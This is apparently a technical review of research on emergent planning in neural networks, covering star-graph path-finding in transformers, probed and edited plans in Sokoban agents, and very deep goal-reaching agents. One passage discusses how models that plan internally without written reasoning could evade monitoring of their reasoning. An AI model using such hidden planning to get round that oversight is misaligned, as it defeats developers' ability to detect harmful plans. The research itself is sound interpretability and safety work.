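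Even with 100 million graphs, Frydenlund's network failed when every branch had exactly four vertices, whether there were two, three, four or five branches (with five seeds for each). Adding graphs with shorter branches made it succeed every time. The tests used the same mixture of lengths, but success required more than 95% accuracy. Since each length was equally common, the network must have solved at least 80% of the graphs with the longest branches.

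Frydenlund trained networks to write the whole path, while Xu and colleagues scored only the first move. The comparison between fixed and mixed lengths is still fair because both used the same training method.

Training on a mixture of branch lengths helps because a network that has learned two lookups from shorter branches needs only one more to solve branches of four. The discovery ceiling measures how many steps a network can learn at once.

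*Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data* also proves that, for the task of applying functions one after another, adding easier problems reduces the training required from exponential to polynomial. In the proof, a later layer gets no useful training signal until the previous layer has learned its part. The easiest problems train the first layer, which makes the next one trainable, so the network learns in order of difficulty even though it trains on all the problems together.

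The proof assumes a simplified transformer with some parameters already fixed in a suitable form, but an experiment with a standard transformer gave a similar result. The standard transformer could not learn to apply four functions in sequence when every training example used four, but it did learn from 100,000 examples that also included sequences of one and two functions.

Mixing branch lengths worked less often as the number of branches grew, at least with this amount of training. When Frydenlund used branches of one to six vertices, 60% of runs succeeded with two branches, 20% with three, and none with four or five. Saparov and colleagues used almost nine times as many examples and a different architecture. Either difference could help explain why their network got so much further.

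Their first networks allowed each token to attend to all the others, while those of Xu and colleagues and Frydenlund allow each token to attend only to earlier ones. Networks with this restriction need different rules depending on whether the next edge on a branch comes earlier or later in the list. Frydenlund removed this complication by listing the edges of each branch in order from the center, with edges from other branches in between. The network then learned branches of exactly four vertices in every run with two, three or four branches, and branches of exactly six vertices in every run with two branches. The limit for a single branch length therefore depends on how the graph is written as well as on the number of steps.

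### What this says about ordinary training

Xu and colleagues regard mixed difficulty as a form of guidance, because it exposes the model to intermediate depths. They wanted to know whether a model finds a long plan when training rewards only the final answer. Their experiments answer that question, but language models train on text that contains problems of many difficulties. They acknowledge that tasks such as proving theorems or writing code may offer more clues than star graphs, which could partly remove the bottleneck.

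Varied training text does not guarantee that a model learns to take several steps internally, though. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested models on questions about birth years after general-purpose pretraining. Every model scored at least 99% when the answer took one lookup, but most did little better than guessing when it took two. Only the largest runs, transformers with 8 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens, reached about 50% on the two-lookup questions. Adding 500 tokens of background text removed most of their advantage over guessing.

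Xu and colleagues are interested in these limits because developers can read a model's written reasoning for signs of harmful plans. If models cannot plan far ahead without writing, this monitoring is harder to evade. They think the discovery ceiling would provide a safety margin if it also applies to other tasks. But the margin depends on how developers train their models. In the small transformer, gradually removing written steps doubled the depth it could handle on graphs with two branches, and in Frydenlund's experiments, adding shorter branches was enough to make four steps learnable.

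## Reinforcement learning in Sokoban: layers, ticks and thinking time

The networks in the graph experiments learned from correct answers. In reinforcement learning, a network instead chooses actions, receives rewards, and becomes more likely to repeat choices that led to high reward. Guez and colleagues trained networks this way to play Sokoban, without giving them the rules of the game or a search algorithm. The larger networks solved more levels and generalized better from few examples, whereas the small transformers of Saparov and colleagues gained little from being made larger. The Sokoban experiments only partly separate the benefit of more parameters from that of more computation.

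### Why Sokoban rewards planning

In Sokoban, the player moves around a walled grid and pushes boxes onto targets. Moving into a box pushes it one square, if the square beyond it is free. The player cannot pull a box or push two at once. In this small level, P is the player, B is a box and T is its target:

```
#######
#   T #
# B   #
# P   #
#######
```

The shortest solution is up, left, up, right, right. If the player instead walks round to the right of the box and pushes it left, the box ends up against the left wall. The player can't stand inside the wall to push it right again, so the box can only move up and down and will never reach the target. That single push makes the level unsolvable, although the game continues. *PACE* (2026) contrasts this with the sliding-tile puzzle, in which the player can undo any mistake.

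The levels in the experiments are 10 × 10 squares, including the outer wall, with four boxes and four targets. One box can block another's route, so the order of the pushes matters. The reward is 10 for finishing a level, 1 for pushing a box onto a target, −1 for pushing a box off a target and −0.01 for every move. The level ends after 120 moves.

Training discounts later rewards by 3% per move. Taufeeque and colleagues report that the median solution in the main training set takes 30 moves. The bonus of 10 for finishing a level 30 moves later is worth 10 × 0.97³⁰, or about 4. A push that earns 1 immediately but makes the level unsolvable therefore loses more reward than it gains, so training favors networks that avoid such pushes.

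The main training set has 900,000 "unfiltered" levels. To make a medium set, Guez and colleagues generated new levels and kept those that a small network, with its memory erased after every move, failed to solve in ten attempts. They made a hard set in a similar way with a larger network. Because the medium levels were chosen to be hard for a small network without memory, they may exaggerate the advantage of larger networks.

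### The DRC network

DRC stands for Deep Repeated ConvLSTM. A ConvLSTM module keeps two vectors of 32 numbers for every square of the board, an output h and a memory c. It updates them using the vectors in the surrounding 3 × 3 block, and applies the same parameters everywhere on the board. DRC(D,N) stacks D modules with separate parameters and runs the whole stack for N ticks before each move. If sₜ₋₁ is the state left over from the previous move and iₜ is the encoded picture of the board, the new state is

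```
sₜ = f(f(… f(sₜ₋₁, iₜ) …, iₜ), iₜ)      with f applied N times
```

where f is one run through the stack. Within f, each module carries out the update

```
c ← F · c + G · tanh(W ∗ x)
h ← O · tanh(c)
```

Here x combines the encoded picture, the output of the module below, and the module's own output from the previous tick. W ∗ x is a 3 × 3 convolution, which computes a weighted sum over neighbouring squares. F, G and O are gates, numbers between 0 and 1 that the module also computes from x. They control how much old memory the module keeps, how much it writes and how much it passes on.

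The bottom module receives the top module's output from the previous tick, so each move applies the modules D × N times in sequence. Each application can carry detailed information one square further across the board, while a pooled summary of all the squares travels faster. The network keeps its state between moves, so the computation can also continue from one move to the next.

| Network | Applications in sequence per move | Separate modules | Parameters in modules | Total parameters |
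|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRC(1,1) | 1 | 1 | 0.14 million | 1.75 million |
| DRC(3,3) | 9 | 3 | 0.43 million | 2.04 million |
| DRC(9,1) | 9 | 9 | 1.30 million | 2.91 million |
| DRC(1,9) | 9 | 1 | 0.14 million | 1.75 million |

Guez and colleagues give the parameter totals for DRC(1,1) and DRC(3,3). The difference implies about 145,000 parameters per module, and the other figures follow from that. Taufeeque and colleagues rebuilt the two networks with fewer parameters in total, 0.99 and 1.29 million, but almost the same number per module.

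### Nine applications arranged in three ways

Three of the networks apply nine modules per move, so comparing them tests whether separate parameters matter. Guez and colleagues averaged five runs for each configuration. On unfiltered levels, nine separate modules learned more slowly at first than three modules run three times, but reached similar performance in the end. One module run nine times did worse than either.

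*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* reports the same ordering for the two extremes. After 100 million moves of training, a DRC(9,1) network solved 94.2% of new levels and a DRC(1,9) network solved 84.9%. Repetition therefore did not fully replace separate parameters. Schwethelm and colleagues found a similar result in looped language models.

The extra parameters of DRC(9,1) helped on harder problems. When Guez and colleagues trained both networks on medium levels, DRC(9,1) again started more slowly, and a shorter experiment would have put DRC(3,3) ahead. But after a billion moves, DRC(9,1) solved 94% of levels, compared with 91.5% for DRC(3,3).

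The DRC(9,1) network trained on medium levels also solved 80% of the hard ones, in less than 48 minutes of testing. A hand-written tree search guided by the much smaller DRC(1,1) solved 94%, but took ten hours. With enough time, adding explicit search to a small network solved more hard levels than enlarging the network.

### Other architectures

The next table compares DRC(3,3) with other networks on new unfiltered levels. Training lengths are in game moves, not parameter updates.

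| Network | How it works | Solved after 20 million moves | Solved after 1 billion moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRC(3,3) | Recurrent, with a state for each square | 80% | 99% |
| ResNet | Many convolutional layers with shortcuts between them, no memory | 14% | 96% |
| CNN | Convolutional layers, no memory | 25% | 92% |
| I2A | Simulates possible futures with a learned model of the game | 21% | 84% |
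| Flat LSTM | Three recurrent modules run three times, without a grid | 5% | 74% |
| VIN | Imitates a standard planning algorithm, value iteration | 12% | 56% |

The CNN and the flat LSTM have almost the same number of parameters as DRC(3,3), about 2.1 million each, so size does not explain DRC(3,3)'s early lead. The flat LSTM also has the same arrangement of modules and ticks but compresses the board into a single vector, so recurrence without a grid was not enough to produce that lead.

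Comparing parameter counts with the ResNet is harder. Guez and colleagues list 52.6 million parameters for it, but Taufeeque and colleagues rebuilt it with 3.1 million and learned from the original researchers that some of the published counts are typos.

Taufeeque and colleagues also trained both networks for longer, to two billion moves. The gap on unfiltered levels almost closed, with DRC(3,3) at 99.3% and the ResNet at 97.9%. On medium levels, which neither had trained on, DRC(3,3) scored 76.6% and the ResNet 59.4%. The ResNet's score was still below the 66.6% that DRC(3,3) had reached after 500 million moves. Much of DRC(3,3)'s advantage does not show on the easier levels, because both networks score close to the maximum there.

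### Generalization improves with size

A large network might solve more levels only because it memorizes more of them. To test this, Guez and colleagues trained DRC(1,1) and DRC(3,3) on 900,000, 10,000 or 1,000 levels and compared their success rates on training levels and new ones. With 10,000 training levels, the gap was 33.5 percentage points for DRC(1,1) but only 6.5 for DRC(3,3). The larger network also had the smaller gap with the other two training sets, and the results were similar in Boxworld, a game about collecting keys in the right order.

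They then took networks trained only on levels with four boxes and tested them on levels with seven, keeping the board the same size. The success rate fell by 3.5% for DRC(3,3) and by 18.5% for DRC(1,1). This is further evidence against memorization.

The advantage did not depend on reinforcement learning. DRC(3,3) again generalized better when the researchers trained the same two networks to imitate an expert's moves, even though both had similar errors on the small training sets.

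These results depend heavily on how well DRC(1,1) was trained. Taufeeque and colleagues reproduced the learning curves of DRC(3,3) and the ResNet but not of DRC(1,1), and their training was less stable. The size of the advantage may therefore depend on details of the training setup.

### Thinking time

Guez and colleagues also gave networks extra computation after training, without changing their parameters, by making them wait for up to ten steps at the start of a level. During these thinking steps, the board stays the same but the network keeps updating its state. DRC networks solved about 5% more medium levels as a result, while the flat LSTM did not improve.

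In the replication by Taufeeque and colleagues, six thinking steps, which add 54 module applications before the first move, raised the success rate of DRC(3,3) by 4.7%. Waiting for more than 16 steps slightly reduced the benefit. In levels that the network could solve only with extra time, it tended to push the first box onto a target too early when it had no thinking steps. The extra time seems to help it avoid pushes that earn an immediate reward but block a later box.

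DRC(1,1) also benefited from thinking steps, so a network does not need several layers or ticks to use extra time. But its size may affect how it uses that time. For DRC(3,3), levels that needed more thinking steps tended to have longer shortest solutions. Taufeeque and colleagues found no such pattern for DRC(1,1), which suggests that the extra steps did not let it plan much further ahead.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, five thinking steps also affected the two extreme shapes differently, raising success on medium levels by 5.3% for DRC(9,1) and 0.8% for DRC(1,9), even though the steps add 45 module applications to both. There was only one network of each shape, so chance could account for some of this difference.

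### Parameters or computation?

The generalization results compare two networks that differ in both layers and ticks. DRC(3,3) has about 300,000 more parameters than DRC(1,1), and Guez and colleagues estimate that it needs around three times the computation. The extra parameters raise the total by only 17%, but they triple the number in the recurrent modules. Training DRC(1,9) and DRC(9,1) on the same 10,000 levels would help separate the effects of layers and ticks, but the researchers ran this test only on DRC(1,1) and DRC(3,3).

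The thinking steps isolate the effect of computation, which helps. Comparing DRC(9,1) with DRC(1,9) isolates the effect of separate parameters, which also help. Neither result measures how much each contributes to the better generalization of DRC(3,3).

More recently, Anokhin, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2026) trained Sokoban agents at three fixed compute budgets in *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers*. The agents make a single pass through their layers per move, and only some carry their state over to the next move. At each budget, the researchers varied how they split the computation between the number of layers, the width of the modules and the number of modules side by side in each layer.

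Agents that carried their state over from one move to the next did best with two to four layers. Agents that didn't carry it over benefited from more layers, and with the largest budget they were still improving at 16, but they scored lower throughout. An agent with memory can continue a computation while it walks towards a box, so it needs fewer layers within each move. Larger budgets improved both kinds of agent at every depth tested, so more computation helped even when it ran in parallel instead of adding sequential steps.

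Sharing parameters can work well in Sokoban. In *Looped Actor*, Rusch, Seyde and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer that repeats one block until its predicted action stops changing. On the levels from Guez and colleagues, its success rate was about twice that of a transformer that had separate layers and 16 times as many parameters. In the levels it solved, it used more repetitions when more pushes remained. The poor result of DRC(1,9) may therefore be due more to repeating a single ConvLSTM module a fixed number of times than to repetition in general.

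These comparisons all measure behaviour, so better shortcuts, rather than search, could explain the larger networks' success. A network might also use thinking steps to let its memory settle, without comparing alternatives. Later researchers used probes to examine what happens inside the networks.

### Why size helped here but not on graphs

One likely reason is that the DRC network's structure suits the game. It has a vector for each square, and its convolutions connect neighbouring squares, which are the ones that affect each other in a push. The transformers in the graph experiments, by contrast, had to learn from a shuffled list of edges which tokens belong together. The poor results of the flat LSTM support this explanation.

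Chung, Anokhin and Krueger (2023), in *Thinker*, likewise attribute DRC's lead over most other methods to a "well-suited prior for the game". Their agent tries out moves in a learned model of the game before each real move. It solved 88% of levels after 20 million moves of training, compared with 80% for DRC(3,3), but after 50 million the scores were 95% and 93%. The built-in ability to try out plans thus gave only a small advantage over a network with a suitable structure, and it required much more computation.

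The training levels also vary in difficulty. When Guez and colleagues cut the number of levels to 1,000, the networks solved a smaller share even of the levels they trained on. They suggest that a large set provides a "natural curriculum", in which success on easier levels prepares the network for harder ones. Shorter branches played the same role in Frydenlund's star graphs.

Rewards for partial progress may help in a similar way. A network that places one box receives more reward than one that places none, so training can improve it before it finishes a level. In the cycle task of Abbe and colleagues, by contrast, a partial solution is no better than a guess. None of the Sokoban experiments removes the reward for single boxes while varying network size, so the importance of this difference is untested.

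The sweeps also enlarged the networks differently. Saparov and colleagues widened transformers that probably had enough layers already. Guez and colleagues added modules and ticks, which lengthened the chain of computation from one module application per move to nine. Even if the tasks had been equally easy to learn, theory would predict a larger gain from the longer chain than from the added width.

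## What the Sokoban networks learned, and when

Success rates can't show whether Sokoban networks use thinking steps to plan or just to let their memory settle. Researchers who examined the networks' internals found plans that grow during these steps. The plans appear early in training, even in networks with a single layer. Whether the networks are searching when they build these plans depends on what counts as evaluating an alternative.

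### Reading a plan and changing it

A linear probe is a simple model trained to predict some fact from a network's activations, the numbers the network computes as it runs. If a probe succeeds, the activations contain the information, but the network may not use it. To test whether it does, researchers edit the activations to change the probe's prediction, then check whether the network's behaviour changes to match.

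Taufeeque and colleagues trained probes on their DRC(3,3) network. The most informative probe uses the activations for one square to predict which way the network will next push a box off that square, if at all. It correctly predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happened.

To change the plan, they made the smallest edit that raises the probe's score for a chosen direction to a set level α. If h is the list of activations and p is the probe's list of weights for that direction, the edited activations are

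h′ = h + max(0, α − h·p) · p / ‖p‖²

The box then moved in the chosen direction in 49% of cases on average. Many failures were pushes that would have left a box stuck against a wall. When the researchers tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any worked, the rate rose to 82%. Edits to a similar probe for the player's movements worked only 21% of the time by the same measure, which suggests the plan mainly concerns the boxes.

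*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* tested another DRC(3,3) network on hand-made levels with a short route and a long one. The network normally took the short route. Edits made it solve the level by the long route in 90% to 99% of cases when the routes were for the player, and in 56% to 81% when they were for a box, depending on the layer. Random edits of similar size succeeded at most about a third of the time. The player's path may have been easier to change because the researchers also marked every square on the short route as one the player would never enter. Without those marks, the edits worked much less often.

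### What thinking time adds

Both groups found that the plan becomes more accurate during thinking steps, and Taufeeque and colleagues found that it also becomes longer. Another experiment in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* shows why this helps. Its levels have one box next to a target at the entrance to a corridor, and another box and target at the far end. Pushing the first box onto the nearby target earns a reward at once but blocks the corridor.

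With a corridor of two squares, the network solved at least half the levels without any thinking steps. It needed two thinking steps to reach that rate with ten squares, and three with fourteen. The probes showed the player's planned path growing backward from the far end of the corridor. When the path reached the entrance, the network changed its first push.

The researchers also made 200 levels of this kind that the network always failed without thinking time. When they edited its plan so that the player would enter the corridor, or so that the first box would move out of the way, the network could solve levels without the extra time. Thinking steps therefore help at least partly by improving the plan, not just by letting the network's memory settle.

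### Walking in circles to gain time

The trained network sometimes walks in a loop, returning to the same square without touching a box, which gives it extra time to compute. Taufeeque and colleagues call this pacing. The network does it even though each move lowers the score by 0.1 points in their version of the game. They recorded 13,702 such loops on medium levels, and most began within the first five moves.

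Several results suggest that the loops serve a purpose. On hard levels, the plan was less accurate at the start of a loop than at matched moments without one (an F1 score of 51% against 68%, where F1 penalizes both missed moves and false predictions). It then improved 60% faster per move. Forcing the network to wait six steps at the start removed about 75% of the early loops. When the researchers replaced a loop with the same number of thinking steps, the network then made the same moves for at least the next 30 steps in at least 60% of levels.

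They also trained networks that could choose to stand still. As they lowered the penalty for waiting, the networks waited more and walked in loops less, so the total time spent on the two stayed about the same.

But the network does not necessarily represent a decision to stop and think. A probe for pacing had an F1 score of only 31%. The network may pace simply because no push in its plan is strong enough yet to determine its next move.

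### How the network builds a plan

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of how the same DRC(3,3) network forms its plan. Its three layers together output 96 numbers for each square of the board. A channel is one of these numbers taken across all the squares. They found that 59 channels represent planned movements. In a "box right" channel, for example, a high value at a square means that the network plans to push a box right from there. Erasing what these 59 channels had stored from earlier moves cut the success rate by 58%, while erasing the other 37 cut it by 11%.

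The small level from the previous section illustrates the method. The box starts just above the player, and each arrow shows which way the box would leave that square:

```
Up first       Right first

#######        #######
# →→T #        #   T #
# ↑   #        # →→↑ #
# P   #        # P   #
#######        #######
```

The network builds a path in four ways:

- **Starting:** Some weights respond to boxes and targets by activating movement channels on nearby squares.
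- **Extending:** Other weights, called plan extension kernels, copy activation from one square to the next. In a "box right" channel, one kernel copies it to the right, which extends a path forward from the box. Another copies it to the left, which extends a path backward from the target. Weaker kernels copy activation between directions, so the path can turn.
- **Pruning:** Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, and the extension kernels carry these back along the path. A path that runs into a wall weakens, and another can grow in its place.
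- **Choosing:** Channels for different directions suppress each other on the same square, so the strongest wins.

In the example, the two routes conflict on the box's square, because one begins with a push up and the other with a push right. The researchers built a larger level with two equally good routes. Both were active at first, but within two steps the slightly stronger one suppressed the other. When they removed the connections between the two channels, both routes stayed active.

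This competition applies only to pushes planned for roughly the next ten moves. Separate channels store later pushes, so the network can plan to push one box rightward across a square and later push another box downward across the same square.

The network usually picks the shorter route, apparently because shorter routes connect to the target sooner and not because it measures their length. When the researchers gave it two partly built routes, of 13 and 7 squares, each two squares short of the target, it chose the longer one. When the longer route had three squares left to fill and the shorter one had two, it chose the shorter.

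The researchers found the same main components in four more DRC(3,3) networks trained from different seeds. They did not analyse other architectures or sizes in this way.

### A limit that more time does not remove

The network's final layers accept only 10 × 10 boards. To test it on larger boards, Taufeeque and colleagues replaced those layers with probes that read the next move from the network's state. They then built levels in which the boxes must follow a long zig-zag path. The network solved these levels on boards up to 15 × 15 but failed on larger ones, however many thinking steps it had.

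The 2025 paper attributes this to activation fading as a path gets longer, so on a large board the forward and backward parts may never meet. When Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the network's state-update weights by 1.2, the network solved zig-zag levels of up to 25 × 25 squares. Larger multipliers could make the activations chaotic and trap the plan in a loop.

The architecture can therefore handle longer paths than the trained network does. Training on small boards gave the network weights just strong enough for those boards, so extra ticks help only while the plan stays strong enough to keep growing.

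### Smaller networks and other architectures

If planning required a large network, we would expect the smaller DRC networks to have no readable plan. All of those tested have one.

| Network | Can a probe read a plan? | Does the plan improve with thinking steps? | Does the network pace? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRC(3,3) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| DRC(1,1) | Yes, but less reliably for distant moves | Yes | Yes |
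| DRC(1,9) | Yes | Yes | Not tested |
| DRC(9,1) | Yes, mainly in layers 6 to 9 | Yes | Not tested |
| ResNet | Yes | No, because it has no memory | No, because it has no memory |

Taufeeque and colleagues report that their three main findings for DRC(3,3) also hold for DRC(1,1): the network represents a plan, improves it with more computation, and paces. Forced thinking time removed about 60% of DRC(1,1)'s early loops, compared with 75% for DRC(3,3), so more of its pacing may be accidental. Only the first finding holds for their ResNet, which computes its plan from scratch at every move and improves it from layer to layer instead of from move to move. The evidence that DRC(1,1) and the ResNet have plans comes from the probe's predictions, not from edits.

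*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* also reports successful edits to DRC(1,9), DRC(9,1) and a different ResNet with 24 blocks of layers. In DRC(9,1), edits to a box's route worked best in layer 6, although probes could read the route slightly better in layer 8. Perhaps earlier layers form a plan for the boxes, and later layers mainly work out how the player should carry it out.

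Size therefore seems to affect how far ahead and how accurately these networks plan, rather than whether they plan. But Taufeeque and colleagues' DRC(1,1) has only 23% fewer parameters than their DRC(3,3), and both have a vector for each square, which makes this kind of plan easy to represent. A much smaller network, or one without a vector for each square, might have no such plan.

### When planning appears during training

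Testing copies of a network saved at different points in training varies the training compute while keeping the network's design fixed. Taufeeque and colleagues measured how much eight thinking steps raised each copy's success rate. Most of the benefit appeared within the first 70 million moves, or 3.5% of training. The benefit grew a little until about 200 million moves, then held steady on hard levels and slowly declined on medium ones.

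After that, the network's success rate on medium levels without thinking steps kept rising, from 48% after 100 million moves to 77% after two billion. The researchers speculate that it learned better heuristics for when to think on medium levels, which would make forced thinking steps less helpful. It might also have learned to form a good plan in fewer ticks. A benefit from thinking steps is therefore a useful sign that planning has begun, but the size of the benefit is a poor measure of how much a well-trained network plans.

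In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, the researchers saved a copy of the network every million moves for the first 50 million of 250 million training moves. They trained new probes for each copy, because what a probe has to predict depends on how the network plays. Most of the plan representation emerged during this period. Copies gained more from five thinking steps when their plans were more readable, and also when their plans improved more during those steps. This fits the idea that the network uses its plan to benefit from thinking time, but many abilities improve together early in training, so the correlation is weak evidence, and the edits in the corridor levels are stronger.

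Taufeeque and colleagues looked for the origin of the mechanism that chooses between directions. They compared s, the average weight connecting channels for the same direction, with c, the average weight connecting channels for different directions:

(s − c) / (|s| + |c|)

This measure jumped from −1 to +1 by about 19 million moves, less than 1% of training. The jump makes the change look more sudden than it was, because the measure equals 1 whenever s is positive and c is negative, even if both are close to zero. The basic pattern appeared early, but the weights kept growing in magnitude for the rest of training, with s reaching about 0.5 and c about −0.2.

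### Does this count as search?

In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded with low confidence that DRC(3,3) does not search, for several reasons. The network changed its plan over time, but they found no sign that it held several plans at once. A probe could read its overall estimate of future reward, but they found no separate estimates for different plans. The number of thinking steps a level needed was also only weakly related to the number of positions examined by A*, a standard search algorithm. This test is not very informative, because A* examines positions one at a time, while the network can extend many paths at once.

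*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* reaches the opposite conclusion, that the network's method resembles a search running forward from boxes and backward from targets in parallel. In some levels, the network first planned to push two boxes to the same target, then redirected one of them. When the researchers added a wall across a planned route, the network planned a new one. When they removed a wall to open a shorter route, it switched to that route in some levels but not others. These are selected examples, so they show that the network can revise its plans but not how often it does.

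The 2025 paper brings the two readings closer together. It shows that two routes for one box can be active at once and that a mechanism keeps only one, which the 2024 paper had looked for but not found. Taufeeque and colleagues now argue that the strength of a path works somewhat like an estimate of its value, and they call the network a mesa-optimizer. But the strength mostly reflects whether the path is free of obstacles and how soon it connects, and it does not account for the disadvantage of a longer path.

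The evidence therefore supports search in a limited sense. For a single box, the network generates alternative routes, tests them against obstacles and keeps one. Nobody has shown that it evaluates plans in the stronger sense of predicting the reward from each complete solution and choosing the best. Much of Sokoban's difficulty lies in the order of the pushes, and Taufeeque and colleagues cannot yet explain what determines when the network switches from one box to another. They also found that moving the player by one square can change the chosen plan for no apparent reason, so this part of the network's play may depend on heuristics.

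## Very deep networks for reaching goals in mazes

In *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025) trained networks with up to 1,024 layers to steer simulated robots to goals, often through mazes. By comparison, the Sokoban network DRC(3,3) applies nine modules in sequence before each move. Deeper networks scored far higher and produced new behaviours, such as vaulting over a maze wall. This is the strongest evidence so far that depth alone can bring new abilities, but it is much weaker evidence of search. The walls of each maze never move, so an agent that can estimate distances well within that maze has little need to plan.

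### Learning from goals reached by accident

The agent controls the joints of a robot, such as a four-legged "ant" or a humanoid. At each step it receives the robot's position and movements and the coordinates of a goal. It learns without demonstrations or a reward.

Contrastive reinforcement learning replaces the reward with a classification task. An agent that misses its goal still ends up somewhere, and its path shows how to get there. One network, the actor, chooses actions, while a critic scores how likely an action is to lead to a goal. Training repeats five steps:

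1. The actor tries to reach assigned goals, and the program stores what happens.
2. The program draws a batch of 512 stored moments. For each, it takes the state s, the action a, and a state g that the robot reached later in the same episode.
3. One encoder network turns s and a into a list of 64 numbers, φ(s, a). Another turns g into a list of the same length, ψ(g). The critic's score is the negative distance between them, f(s, a, g) = −‖φ(s, a) − ψ(g)‖.
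4. For each state and action, the critic has to pick out the later state that belongs to them from the others in the batch.
5. The actor's parameters change so that it chooses actions with higher scores.

The critic's loss for example i in step 4 is

−log [ exp f(sᵢ, aᵢ, gᵢ) / Σⱼ exp f(sᵢ, aᵢ, gⱼ) ]

Suppose the right candidate is at distance 1 and the other two are at distances 3 and 4. The critic then gives the right one a probability of 84%. Training raises this probability by pulling matching pairs together and pushing others apart, so a short distance comes to mean that the robot is likely to reach the goal soon.

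Park, Son and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperspherical Contrastive Representations Unlock Planning and Exploration*, explain that the discount factor sets how far ahead the later states lie. Wang and colleagues used 0.99, which puts these states 100 steps ahead on average. Ignoring the end of the episode, about 10% lie within ten steps and 13% lie more than 200 steps ahead. Training therefore mixes easy and hard goals, much like the mixed branch lengths that made star graphs learnable. This mix may be one reason very deep networks can learn here, but the experiments did not test it.

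### Making great depth trainable

In a plain stack of hundreds of layers, the signal that tells the early layers how to change can fade or explode on its way back from the output. Wang and colleagues group the layers into blocks of four and add each block's output to its input:

hᵢ₊₁ = hᵢ + Fᵢ(hᵢ)

These residual connections let the training signal pass through the addition unchanged, and they let a block leave the vector almost as it was when changing it wouldn't help. Within a block, each layer rescales its vector to a standard mean and spread (layer normalization), then applies a smooth function called Swish. Performance was much worse without normalization, and replacing Swish with the more common ReLU made extra depth less useful.

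The researchers deepened all three networks together, and the stated depth is the number of layers in each. In the largest run, the actor's loss exploded early in training, so they kept the actor at 512 layers and gave only the encoders 1,024.

### What changed between 4 and 1,024 layers

The table shows how many steps of a 1,000-step episode the agent spent near its goal.

| Task | 4 layers | 64 layers |
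|---|---|---|
| Arm Push Easy | 308 | 762 |
| Arm Push Hard | 171 | 410 |
| Arm Binpick Hard | 38 | 219 |
| Ant U4-Maze | 11.4 | 286 |
| Ant U5-Maze | 0.97 | 61 |
| Ant Big Maze | 61 | 441 |
| Ant Hardest Maze | 215 | 387 |
| Humanoid (no maze) | 12.6 | 649 |
| Humanoid U-Maze | 3.2 | 159 |
| Humanoid Big Maze | 0.06 | 59 |

The largest relative gains started from scores near zero. The score on Humanoid Big Maze rose about a thousandfold, but the 64-layer agent still spent only 6% of its time near the goal. The largest absolute gain in time steps near the goal came on the humanoid task without a maze, where there is no route to find. Much of the benefit of depth must therefore come from better control of the body.

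Scores often jumped at a particular depth, such as 8 layers on Ant Big Maze and 64 on Humanoid U-Maze. The jumps may exaggerate how suddenly the skill appears, because an agent that gets most of the way to a goal scores the same as one that never moves.

The humanoid's behaviour also changed with depth. With 4 layers it fell or threw itself towards the goal, and with 16 it walked upright. In the U-Maze, a 64-layer agent struggled to get around the wall and collapsed. With 256 layers, some agents folded forward and launched themselves over the wall, while others sat on it and wriggled across. These are new physical skills, but going over the wall also avoids the longer route around it. Scores on this maze were still rising at 1,024 layers. Training took 134 hours at that depth and about 3 hours with 4 layers.

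### Depth compared with width

Wang and colleagues also increased the width of 4-layer networks from 256 to as much as 2,048. Wider networks did better, but an 8-layer network of width 256 beat the widest of them on all three tasks tested.

The comparison gives the widest network an advantage, because it has many more parameters than the 8-layer network. Each layer of width w has about w² parameters, so the widest network has 16.8 million in these layers and the 8-layer network has 0.5 million. A 4-layer network with as many parameters as the 8-layer one would have a width of about 362. Since performance rose with width, this narrower network would probably have done worse than the widest one, and so worse than the 8-layer one.

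This result differs from that of Xu and colleagues, whose small transformers failed on longer star-graph branches however many layers they had. It also goes beyond an earlier sweep in *Accelerating Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning Algorithms and Research* (Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the tasks. In that sweep, depth helped narrower networks but not those of width 1,024, although the deepest had only four layers.

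### Which parts need to be deep

Deepening the critic helped more than deepening the actor on Arm Push Easy, while the actor's depth mattered more on Ant Big Maze. With the humanoid, both networks had to be deepened. Larger batches made little difference to 4-layer networks but helped deeper ones.

A deeper agent might do better because it explores more and so collects better data, or because it learns more from the same data. To separate these effects, Wang and colleagues had one agent collect data while a deep network and a shallow one learned from it without acting. The deep learner did much better than the shallow one when the collector was deep, but both did poorly when the collector was shallow. Depth therefore helps in both ways, but a deep network can't make up for data that covers too little of the maze.

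### Training on short goals and testing on long ones

In another experiment, the researchers trained agents in Ant U-Maze on starts and goals at most 3 units apart, then tested them on goals farther away. Agents with 4 layers reached only the easiest goal, 4 units from the start. The 16-layer agents had moderate success, and the 64-layer agents sometimes reached the hardest goal, which required crossing the 6-unit span of the maze.

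The deeper networks apparently combined short journeys into longer ones. However, the critic learns from wherever the agent goes, not only from its assigned goals. If some agents wandered past their goals, they may have provided examples of longer journeys during training.

Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues (2025), in *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?*, found a similar benefit on a grid where the agent carries boxes to targets. Agents trained to move two boxes were tested on moving three, and larger critics narrowed the gap between training and test scores. Those critics were deeper and wider, so depth may not be the cause. In a harder test with small critics, agents trained to move boxes between neighbouring quarters of the board had to move them to the diagonally opposite quarter. Agents using the best method were nearly perfect with one box but failed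 completely with four, often because they moved boxes into arrangements they had never seen in training.

### Where depth did not help

Going beyond 4 layers did not improve three standard methods that estimate future reward: SAC, and versions of SAC and TD3 that also learn from goals reached by accident. SAC with a network of ordinary size still matched the 64-layer contrastive agents on both humanoid mazes. On Humanoid U-Maze, it trained in 3 hours, compared with 47 for the contrastive agent.

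Depth also gave little benefit to contrastive agents that learned from a fixed set of recordings instead of exploring. Going from 4 to 64 layers sharply reduced performance in two of three environments and improved it slightly in the third. Good coverage is evidently not the only thing that matters, because the deep learners in the earlier experiment didn't collect their own data either, although they learned from a stream of data that kept changing as the collector improved.

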